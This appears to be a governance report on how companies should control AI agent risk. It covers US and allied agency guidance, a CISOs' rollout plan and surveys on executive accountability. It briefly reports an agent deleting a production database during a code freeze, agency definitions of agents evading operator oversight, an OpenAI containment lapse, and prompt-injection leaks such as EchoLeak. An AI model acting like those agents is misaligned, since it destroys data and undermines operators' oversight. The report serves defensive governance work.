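None of this guidance is binding. The agencies describe their material as general and warn readers not to treat it as legal advice. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies. One of these directives, BOD 26-04, covers which security updates to install first, but it doesn't bind private companies or address AI agents.

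A company whose agent leaks personal data may still have broken data protection law or a contract. Courts and insurers could also come to treat the agencies' advice as a description of reasonable care. A company that gives an agent unrestricted access to its finance system should therefore at least write down its reasons.

### CISA's advice on faster containment

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert about attackers who use tools such as Artex, in which agents automate stages of a break-in. The agency had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) highlights CISA's call for tighter access controls and advance authorisation.

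CISA advises organisations to identify who owns each system and to designate people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. An engineer could then disconnect a server or cancel a token at night without having to find an executive first.

Containing an attack involves noticing it, getting permission to act, and acting. Advance authorisation shortens only the second step. In the 14-minute attack that David Kennedy described, even a short search for an executive to give permission would have taken too long. But advance authorisation alone would not have saved the company, because it noticed nothing for hours. CISA therefore also recommends watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools.

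The alert is about attackers' agents, but its advice on authorisation applies equally to a company's own. The engineer cancels the same token whether a thief is using it or the invoice agent has gone wrong. The FBI published related advice a day later. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes it as a six-step approach called Countershift, meant to help organisations respond faster and to simplify reporting to the authorities.

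### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST's work matters because companies and auditors often turn its publications into checklists. An executive order of September 2026 requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so some of NIST's recent titles sound more dramatic than their contents.

NIST has made some progress on agent identity. In their February paper, Booth and colleagues asked how a company should identify agents and what information should accompany each identity. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that the project would look for ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the person who delegated the authority. NIST wants to adapt existing standards for this instead of inventing new ones. A series of posts followed, beginning in August with *Back to the Future*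 (Fisher, 2026) and continuing in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Companies can already use some of these standards. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties an access token to a secret key held by the program meant to use it. The program signs each request with the key, and the receiving system rejects a request that has the right token but the wrong signature. Had Salesloft Drift's tokens been protected this way, a thief who copied only the tokens could not have used them. But the actual thieves were inside Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to copy the keys too. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

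NIST's work on security controls for agents is much further behind. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from it adapted to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one planned overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The concept paper appeared in August 2025. When NIST updated the project's page in October 2026, it listed no draft of either overlay. The only outline available was for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications.

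NIST responded faster to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

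The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. By this definition, the Replit agent's deletion during a code freeze was a control incident, but a theft through EchoLeak would not have been. The distinction is useful to researchers who study how models behave, but the engineer on duty has to stop the agent before knowing the cause, so a company's own rules should cover both kinds of incident.

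The agencies also define near-misses as events that did not become incidents but carried a foreseeable risk of doing so, and they recommend setting criteria for them in advance. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have counted as at least a near-miss.

### The CISOs' 90-day plan

CISOs have also written guidance for one another. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly in early 2026 through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a members-only community for security executives. Their guidance, published in July, includes CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), which is a few pages long and sets out a 90-day plan.

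In the first 30 days, the company forms a governance team, lists the AI it already uses, sorts uses by risk and drafts an acceptable-use policy. In the second month, it decides how to review new agents, sets standards for logging and access, trains staff and begins controlled pilots. In the third month, it reviews the pilots, approves the first agents for real work, connects their monitoring to the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks) and rehearses an incident.

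It makes sense to begin by listing the company's agents. An SC Media guide to managing agents explains that a company can't assign an owner to an agent it hasn't found. Business units can then go through the list and claim the agents they recognise. Any agent that nobody claims is an obvious candidate for suspension.

The CISOs base their controls on a few principles. They want companies to treat every agent as an identity, with an owner, permissions and logs. They also want stronger approval, monitoring and rollback controls for agents that can do more without asking. They warn that agent risk often begins with excessive access to sensitive data, which fits the EchoLeak and Drift cases.

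Under the plan, pilots begin in the second month, but the security operations centre may not see what the agents are doing until the third. The shutdown rehearsal also comes in the third month, when the company is already approving agents for real work. It would be safer to connect the monitoring and rehearse a shutdown before the first pilot. For one agent with a few tools, this shouldn't take long.

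The toolkit is least specific about who must take part. The CISOs tell companies to form a governance team but don't say who should sit on it. They mention business teams, which need a clear way to experiment safely. They also expect the board to ask "Who owns those risks?" but leave the answer to each company. Subscribers to a CyberRisk Alliance programme also get a matrix of human approval steps and a framework for shutting agents down, and these may be more specific.

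More than 30 CISOs discussed agents for weeks, but their published plan doesn't name the CIO or the CDO, so it supports joint decisions less than one might expect. They may have taken the CIO's involvement for granted, since hardly anyone can set access standards without IT. The CDO's absence is harder to explain, because the CISOs see access to sensitive data as a common starting point for agent risk.

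### Taking the invoice agent through approval

Suppose the manufacturer from the invoice example decides to follow this guidance. Its agent fails the agencies' first test because it can see supplier bank details, which are sensitive. The company could drop the project, but the data team points out that the agent doesn't need account numbers to check whether an invoice matches an order or to know where to send a question. IT then changes the connector to leave out the bank details.

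The company then runs a pilot in which the agent drafts replies and a clerk sends them. If the agent drafts 400 replies a month, the clerk has about 20 to check each working day and can check them properly in an hour. The company can spare that hour for a month or two, and the pilot follows the agencies' advice to increase an agent's independence gradually.

A pilot with no harmful drafts is only limited evidence that the agent is safe. If 0.75 per cent of the agent's drafts were harmful, a month of 400 drafts would still contain no harmful ones about one time in twenty (0.9925^400 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the agent would send about three harmful messages a month once the clerk stopped checking. An ordinary month may also include no attacks, so the security team should send the agent some emails with planted instructions during the pilot, as part of the red teaming the agencies recommend.

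The company decides who does what for each category of risk before the agent sends anything on its own. In the table below, a dagger (†) marks cells whose content comes from the agencies, the CISOs or SC Media. The other cells are illustrations written for this report.

| Risk | Who supplies the facts | Who decides | Who can stop the agent | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Finance lists the tasks, and the data team says which fields are sensitive | The CIO's staff grant access within limits set by the CDO | People designated in advance for preapproved containment † | Changes to the agent's identity and privileges † |
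| Design and configuration | IT lists the connectors and their settings | The CISO approves the design before launch | IT, by disabling a connector | A registry of trusted outside components † |
| Behavioural | Clerks report odd messages | Designers or operators decide which actions need approval † | Software that restricts permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly † | Prompts, tool calls and actions † |
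| Structural | Security maps every system the agent touches | The CISO, CIO and CDO review the whole combination | Security, by cutting the agent off from other systems | Exchanges with other agents, in one log † |
| Accountability | Finance claims the agent from the company's inventory † | The finance director, as the agent's named owner | The owner or the engineer on duty | Who is responsible for errors † |

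The published guidance fills all of the last column but only four of the other 15 cells. The experts are much clearer about what a company should record than about who should act on it.

All three executives decide together only in the structural row. In that joint review, somebody would notice the combination of permissions that exposed the supplier list. One joint review per agent, repeated whenever the agent gets a new tool, might be enough. The three teams could then handle most individual permissions separately, as they do now. Each review also needs to set a date for the next, because the purchasing agent in the agencies' scenario kept permissions that nobody had looked at since its launch.

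### Too slow or too general?

There is a good case that the guidance is too slow. The Five Eyes guidance came nearly 11 months after the disclosure of EchoLeak and about three months after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. An employee can install an agent like OpenClaw in minutes, while the CISOs' plan takes 90 days and NIST has worked on its agent overlays for more than a year without producing a draft.

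Most of the damage so far arguably came from companies not following old advice. The broad token at PocketOS and the "Allow All" grant at Vercel were failures of least privilege, a rule much older than language models. CISA writes that even attackers' agents use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more targets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. If that is right, publishing the guidance a year earlier would have made little difference to companies that were already ignoring its main points.

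This reply works well for stolen tokens and deleted databases but is less convincing for prompt injection, since EchoLeak broke no access rule and would have passed the usual checks. The agencies partly concede this, describing the relevant standards as immature and advising companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until the standards improve.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, makes another criticism, that NIST's playbook leaves the victims of these agents "dangerously exposed". The October practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for their reports, but they are written for the organisation that runs the agent. A company in Hugging Face's position would get more help from CISA's November alert, which is written for defenders.

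The complaint that the guidance is too general seems stronger than the complaint about speed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. Some, such as making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, are far beyond a manufacturer with two IT staff. That company would do better to start with narrow credentials and a named person who can revoke them. The guidance's "Governance" section has only three recommendations. One is to define who owns the risk, but it gives no example of how a company might do so.

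The agencies have a reason to be vague about this. They write for ministries, hospitals and small firms in five countries, and many organisations don't have a CISO. Guidance that assigned each decision to a particular executive would be wrong for many readers. But the agencies could have included a blank table like the one above for each organisation to fill in with names.

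## Who is accountable for agent risk

Published guidance tells companies to decide who is accountable for agent risk but rarely suggests who that should be. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what companies have decided. Most cover AI governance, the rules for which AI systems a company may use and for what, so the answers apply to chatbots and other AI software as well as agents.

### How the answer changes with company size

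The most detailed survey comes from IANS, which sells research and advice to security teams, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 514 CISOs answered the survey's questions on AI, including which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance.

| Company revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable |
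|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion and above | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22 per cent. Only about three more people gave that answer than named the CIO, so the order could easily be chance. The fall in the CISO's share from 26 to 7 per cent is much too large to be chance. Across all 514 answers, about 18 per cent named the CISO and about 26 per cent named the CIO. Hinton gives no figure for chief data officers.

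In each company size group, between 15 and 19 per cent of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable. Large companies don't seem any more likely than small ones to have chosen one.

Many companies have instead created a new post inside the security team. Sixty-five per cent of the largest companies had a head of AI security, a security leader responsible for AI risk. This was a dedicated job at 18 per cent and combined with another leadership role at 47 per cent. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) compares the 65 per cent with 9 per cent of mid-sized companies and 6 per cent of small ones, but the lower figures appear to count only dedicated posts. When combined roles are included, 44 per cent of companies under $1 billion had a head of AI security, so the gap is far smaller.

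At the largest companies, someone on the security team usually works on AI risk, while another executive is usually accountable for the rules. This can work well if the two talk to each other, but the survey didn't measure whether they do.

Both sponsors have a financial interest in the subject, since Artico earns money by filling senior security posts and IANS sells to CISOs. In April, IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argued that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO". The October survey found that few large companies had put the CISO in charge of AI, and this finding is somewhat easier to believe because it goes against IANS's own argument.

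### Why Splunk found 96 per cent

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* seems to contradict all this. In its survey of 650 CISOs, 96 per cent were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk concludes that CISOs are the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations.

The difference in wording explains most of the gap. Several executives can be responsible for AI governance, but only one can have primary accountability for it. A CISO who sits on a committee that reviews new AI tools could truthfully tell Splunk that they are responsible for AI governance and tell IANS that the CIO has primary accountability. Splunk describes CISOs taking part in such committees, so calling them "policy leaders" goes further than its evidence.

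Differences in date and sample probably matter less. Splunk collected its responses in July and August 2025, while IANS and Artico surveyed CISOs and their staff in 2025 and 2026. The share of CISOs with these duties is unlikely to have fallen from nearly all to fewer than one in five in that time, even if some duties moved to other executives. Splunk's respondents came from nine countries and included the public sector. A different mix of company sizes can't explain the result, because the share was no higher than 26 per cent in any of IANS's three size groups, so no weighting of them could exceed that.

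Splunk, which Cisco owns, sells security and monitoring software to CISOs. It benefits if companies treat the CISO as the person in charge of AI, because the CISO may then control more of the budget.

Other surveys fall between these two. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. In a report from the security company Check Point, summarised by TechInformed, 44 per cent of respondents named the CISO or security team as primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40 per cent a cross-functional committee and 36 per cent the CIO or IT leadership. The figures total 120 per cent, so some respondents must have named more than one "primary" owner. For its *Global Security Research Report*, Fastly, which sells website delivery and security services, asked 2,000 IT decision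 makers about breaches.

| Survey | What the CISO or security team answers for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | AI governance, as the primary owner | 7–26%, by company size |
| Zeltser and Yu | AI security decisions, as the primary owner | Fewer than half |
| Check Point | AI security risk, as a primary owner | 44% |
| Fastly | A breach, as the person ultimately accountable | 73% |
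| Splunk | AI governance and risk management, perhaps with others | 96% |

The surveys asked different people, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the first four rows suggest that companies turn to the CISO more often about a breach than about the rules for using AI. If so, many CISOs answer for the results of other people's decisions.

### Agents as insiders, and the CISO's own liability

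*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Trellix of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 78 per cent included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, which is the risk from those who already have legitimate access. This is a sensible way to classify an agent that uses an employee's permissions, since a deceived agent can do much the same damage as a deceived employee.

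Ninety-five per cent of respondents said that an agent or other autonomous system had been linked to an insider incident in the past year. This figure is a poor measure of harm because it counts any link, however minor the incident. Employees still caused most incidents. On average, careless or accidental actions accounted for 43 per cent, deliberate abuse for 29 per cent, and AI or autonomous systems for 28 per cent.

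Respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident took about seven hours and responding took another eight. The thieves who used Drift's token exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The most common barrier to faster detection, at 46 per cent, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, which the security team can't change alone.

Ninety-two per cent of the CISOs in Trellix's survey also said their accountability for insider incidents had grown during the year, 69 per cent worried about their own liability, and 74 per cent said their board didn't clearly understand the risk. Trellix sells products to detect and respond to attacks, so it benefits when CISOs are worried. But Splunk's survey also found concern about personal liability for security incidents, among 78 per cent of respondents, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

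CISOs also have a reason to want more responsibility for AI. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US CISOs who oversaw all seven AI security functions listed in a survey were twice as likely to get a raise of more than 10 per cent. Those CISOs may work for companies that are growing faster. Even so, CISOs are not neutral when they say in surveys that AI belongs to security.

### Shared responsibility or one accountable executive

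Those who favour shared responsibility argue that no single team knows enough to manage agent risk alone. CIO Dive quotes Aunshul Rege of Temple University, who sees "a shift toward shared responsibility" because human resources, finance and legal departments all use AI in ways that security can't govern by itself. Shiva Varma of the research firm Gartner also thinks agents are making security a matter for the whole organisation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests that a technology leader such as the CIO should choose the models, the security team should set the controls, and human resources should deal with employees who break the rules.

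In ITPro, Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, describes a misconfigured agent set up by a company's security team. Thousands of employees could query it, and it had access to the company's financial models, strategic documents and internal messages. Vintz uses the case to argue that several departments should assess agents, and a data officer might well have asked why this one could read the financial models. But the security team could also have caught the mistake by logging in as an ordinary employee and asking the agent for something confidential.

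Advocates of a single accountable executive argue that somebody must be able to say no. The advisory firm Cherry Bekaert, in *Who Owns AI Risk*, recommends giving a chief AI officer clear authority to do so, even when that slows AI adoption. It warns that a board loses confidence if answering a simple question about AI requires gathering four executives who each own part of the answer. IANS would give the job to the CISO, who it says has the necessary technical knowledge, experience of risk and view across departments.

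There is some evidence that a clear owner helps. In Zeltser's survey, one in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. The second group was about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as respondents whose CISO was accountable. But that group was small, and a company that neglects AI security will probably also neglect to choose an owner, so the lack of an owner may not have caused the lack of controls.

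Nick Kakolowski of IANS, quoted in IT Brief New Zealand, links CISOs' long-term confidence to clear accountability, leaders who understand the risk, and enough staff and money. This evidence is limited because it concerns how CISOs feel about the next two years. Security Today (2026) reports that 80 per cent of optimistic CISOs rated their leaders' understanding of AI risk as fair or good, compared with 48 per cent of pessimistic CISOs. Good leadership could make CISOs more optimistic, but optimistic CISOs may also rate their leaders more highly.

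Deloitte combines the two positions. It wants several functions to share the work on each significant use of AI, and one owner to be accountable for the outcome. Every such use would have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk. A map of decision rights would show who may approve deployment, who may pause or restrict the system, and whom to consult or inform. The CISO would help set the controls without becoming the default owner of the business result.

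This removes much of the disagreement, because people can share the work while one person answers for the result, but it doesn't settle who that person should be. The finance director benefits when an invoice agent runs without interruption, and so may be too slow to stop it. A CISO may be too quick to refuse the agent, because they would get a lot of blame for a leak but little credit for invoices it processes correctly. Deloitte's approach seems the best of these for a single agent, as long as the overseer of risk can pause the agent without the business owner's permission. Otherwise the business owner, who has the most to lose from a pause, could veto it.

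### Authority that matches the blame

Marshall Erwin, the CISO of Fastly, accepts in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026) that CISOs should answer for the risks within their remit, but he is more concerned with what the role allows them to do than with who holds it. One team may be responsible for a weakness, another for the affected servers and a third for the response. In Fastly's survey, 73 per cent of organisations held the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach, but IT operations took part in managing incidents at 69 per cent and cybersecurity teams at 64 per cent. Forty-three per cent said ownership was clear, and the same share said it was not.

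Erwin therefore wants boards to ask whether the CISO spotted a risk, whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with it, and who accepted the risk if the company put off acting. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports similar advice from other experts, who say a CISO's authority must match their accountability.

CISOs have an obvious interest in this argument, but acting on it would also protect the company, because blaming a CISO who can't stop a dangerous agent doesn't make the agent any safer. Erwin also criticises some measures that CISOs would welcome, pointing out that legal support and better disclosure procedures "do not patch systems", though they may protect an executive.

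If the data team sets the rules for supplier records and IT grants the access, each should answer for its own decision, and the CISO should answer for less. But after a leak, all three could show that they had done their part correctly. *Five Signs Your Organization Is Underestimating AI Risk at Senior Levels*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, says that boards want to know who approved a failed system and who was overseeing it. A company needs to be able to answer that for the combination of permissions as well as for each one, which is another reason to name one owner per agent.

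### The data teams' case

The case for involving data teams is that controlling an agent begins with controlling the data it uses. The compliance software company Drata makes this argument in Lasky (2026), *SIW Executive Q&A*, which says that many security teams concentrate on governing the AI tools themselves. A company may approve an assistant without knowing which records it can retrieve.

Part of the case concerns confidentiality. Bain's *Agentic AI Governance* says that agents act on documents, spreadsheets, recordings and images, which most companies have never managed as carefully as the structured data in their databases. This fits EchoLeak, where the possible loss depended on file permissions that had accumulated over years. Another part concerns accuracy, which security teams seldom deal with. BCG's *Managing Data Risk in the Age of Agentic AI* says that bad data used to produce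 a wrong report, which somebody could question, whereas an agent can act on bad data before anyone intervenes. Even a perfectly secure invoice agent would pay the wrong supplier if the supplier records were wrong.

Built In describes how data teams could enforce their rules:

1. The agent sends its request for data to a governance layer instead of directly to the database.
2. The layer checks the agent's permissions and records the request.
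3. It hides or filters fields according to the agent's role and the context.
4. The system labels the agent's output with where the information came from.

IT would have to route every connector through the layer, and security would want its records. TechTarget's *Data governance roles and responsibilities* also extends data governance to monitoring agents' behaviour and controlling non-human identities. Security and IT are already responsible for both, so a data team that followed this advice without talking to them would add another set of rules for the same accounts.

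Microsoft accepts part of the data teams' argument in a joint playbook, which recommends that the company define a shared data classification scheme in the first week. But the playbook is addressed to CIOs and CISOs, and in many companies classification is the chief data officer's job.

The argument for classifying data is strong when an attacker steals data by deceiving an agent, because a label that software enforces still works after the attacker has fooled the model. The argument doesn't cover every agent accident, since Replit's agent would have deleted the database however well its contents were classified. Drata, Bain and BCG also have a commercial interest here, as they all sell products or advice for this kind of work.

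Gartner's *Data Security Has an Architecture Problem, Not a Governance Problem* (2026) attributes the conflicts between data chiefs, CISOs and privacy leaders to security systems that have become fragmented over the past decade, more than to disputes over who decides. This is partly right, since no committee can enforce a rule that the company's systems can't apply. But even with better systems, somebody still has to decide what the rule should be.

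### Where joint work breaks down

In Splunk's survey, the most common obstacle to cooperation among executives was that non-technical leaders knew too little about cybersecurity, at 85 per cent, followed by differences over how much risk to accept, at 71 per cent. More meetings may not help with those differences. If the CIO's bonus depends on launching agents and the CISO's job depends on avoiding breaches, the two can understand each other and still disagree. In IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), the firm's Jeff Brown calls the lack of a defined risk appetite the most common governance gap IANS sees. Only the chief executive or the board can settle how much risk the company will accept.

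Approvals also take time. *Control* (2026), by Box, which sells document storage and management, finds that governance designed only for human workflows can slow the deployment of agents. If IT, data and security each need a week to review an agent, reviewing it one after another takes three weeks, while reviewing it at the same time takes one. The business has to wait again each time the agent gets a new tool. Long waits also make unapproved agents more attractive.

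The most serious failure occurs when everyone shares a duty and nobody does it. Zeltser warns of this, and CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* says that in many companies the answer to who owns AI risk is "everyone, which means no one".

Whether sharing a task helps or hurts can depend on whether one team could do it alone. Suppose that three teams share a task and each acts only half the time because it expects the others to do it. If any one team could do the whole task, such as cancelling a forgotten token, it remains undone in 12.5 per cent of cases (0.5^3). A single owner who acts nine times in ten would do slightly better. But if the task needs a contribution from every team, as a review of the invoice agent's combined permissions does, it is completed in only 12.5 per cent of cases. Even if each team acted nine times in ten, the review would be completed only 73 per cent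 of the time (0.9^3). These figures assume that the teams act independently. A named owner who chases the missing contributions can do much better, so a single owner matters more for tasks that need every team than for tasks one team could do alone.

In an IANS survey of 113 CISOs, 60 per cent said their companies kept a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 21 per cent had a dedicated inventory of non-human identities, and 14 per cent included those identities in regular access reviews. Fewer companies may review what agents can reach because that takes several teams, whereas one team can list approved tools. The survey didn't cover the reasons, though, and some companies may not have got round to it. IANS also says that companies often deployed AI before they wrote rules for it, which left security teams responsible for decisions they hadn't made.

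### Whether agents have increased collaboration

The surveys and company accounts show that security, IT and data teams have overlapping duties, but not that agents have made them work together more. Three teams can each have duties towards the same agent and hardly speak to one another. The executives in Okta's survey who complained of silos have probably seen this happen.

To show that joint work has increased, a survey would have to ask the same question about it at least twice. IANS and Artico first asked about accountability for AI in 2026, so their survey has no trend yet. Splunk has figures from two years on worries about liability, but none on collaboration. Its CISOs also answered in the summer of 2025, when only 6 per cent used agents in their own security work, so their work with other executives probably did not come from much experience with agents. Trellix's respondents said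 their accountability had grown, but this does not mean they received more help.

Fastly's surveys allow a rare comparison between years. Security Magazine's *36% of organizations have outlined roles within cybersecurity teams* (2025) reports that 93 per cent of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of concerns about CISOs' liability, and 41 per cent had involved the CISO more in strategic decisions at board level. In the 2026 survey, 94 per cent were making such changes, but the first figure was already so high that it could barely rise. The earlier changes also followed new US disclosure rules from 2023, so agents can't have been the only cause. Nor can agents fully explain the growth since 2023 in the number of companies with a CISO, because it began before most companies had agents.

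Erwin reports that half of the organisations that called themselves "AI-first" lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23 per cent of the others. This counts against the claim that adopting AI reliably pushes teams into orderly cooperation, because if it did, the AI-first organisations should have clearer accountability than the rest. It does not refute the claim, since companies in a hurry to adopt AI may have been careless about accountability all along, and teams can work together a great deal without having settled who is in charge.

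Company accounts are more encouraging but few. Deloitte cites an interview with leaders at memory-chip maker Micron, under a headline saying that AI has "turbocharged" collaboration. Hanan Szwarcbord, Micron's chief security officer, suggests making the choice of tools a joint process "so it's not just IT imposing one". This recommendation doesn't show how often Micron's teams worked together before.

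The clearest example of an agent incident leading to joint work is OpenAI's plan for handling serious alerts, which it announced in its report on the Hugging Face break-in. But the plan has security work with researchers, not with a data team.
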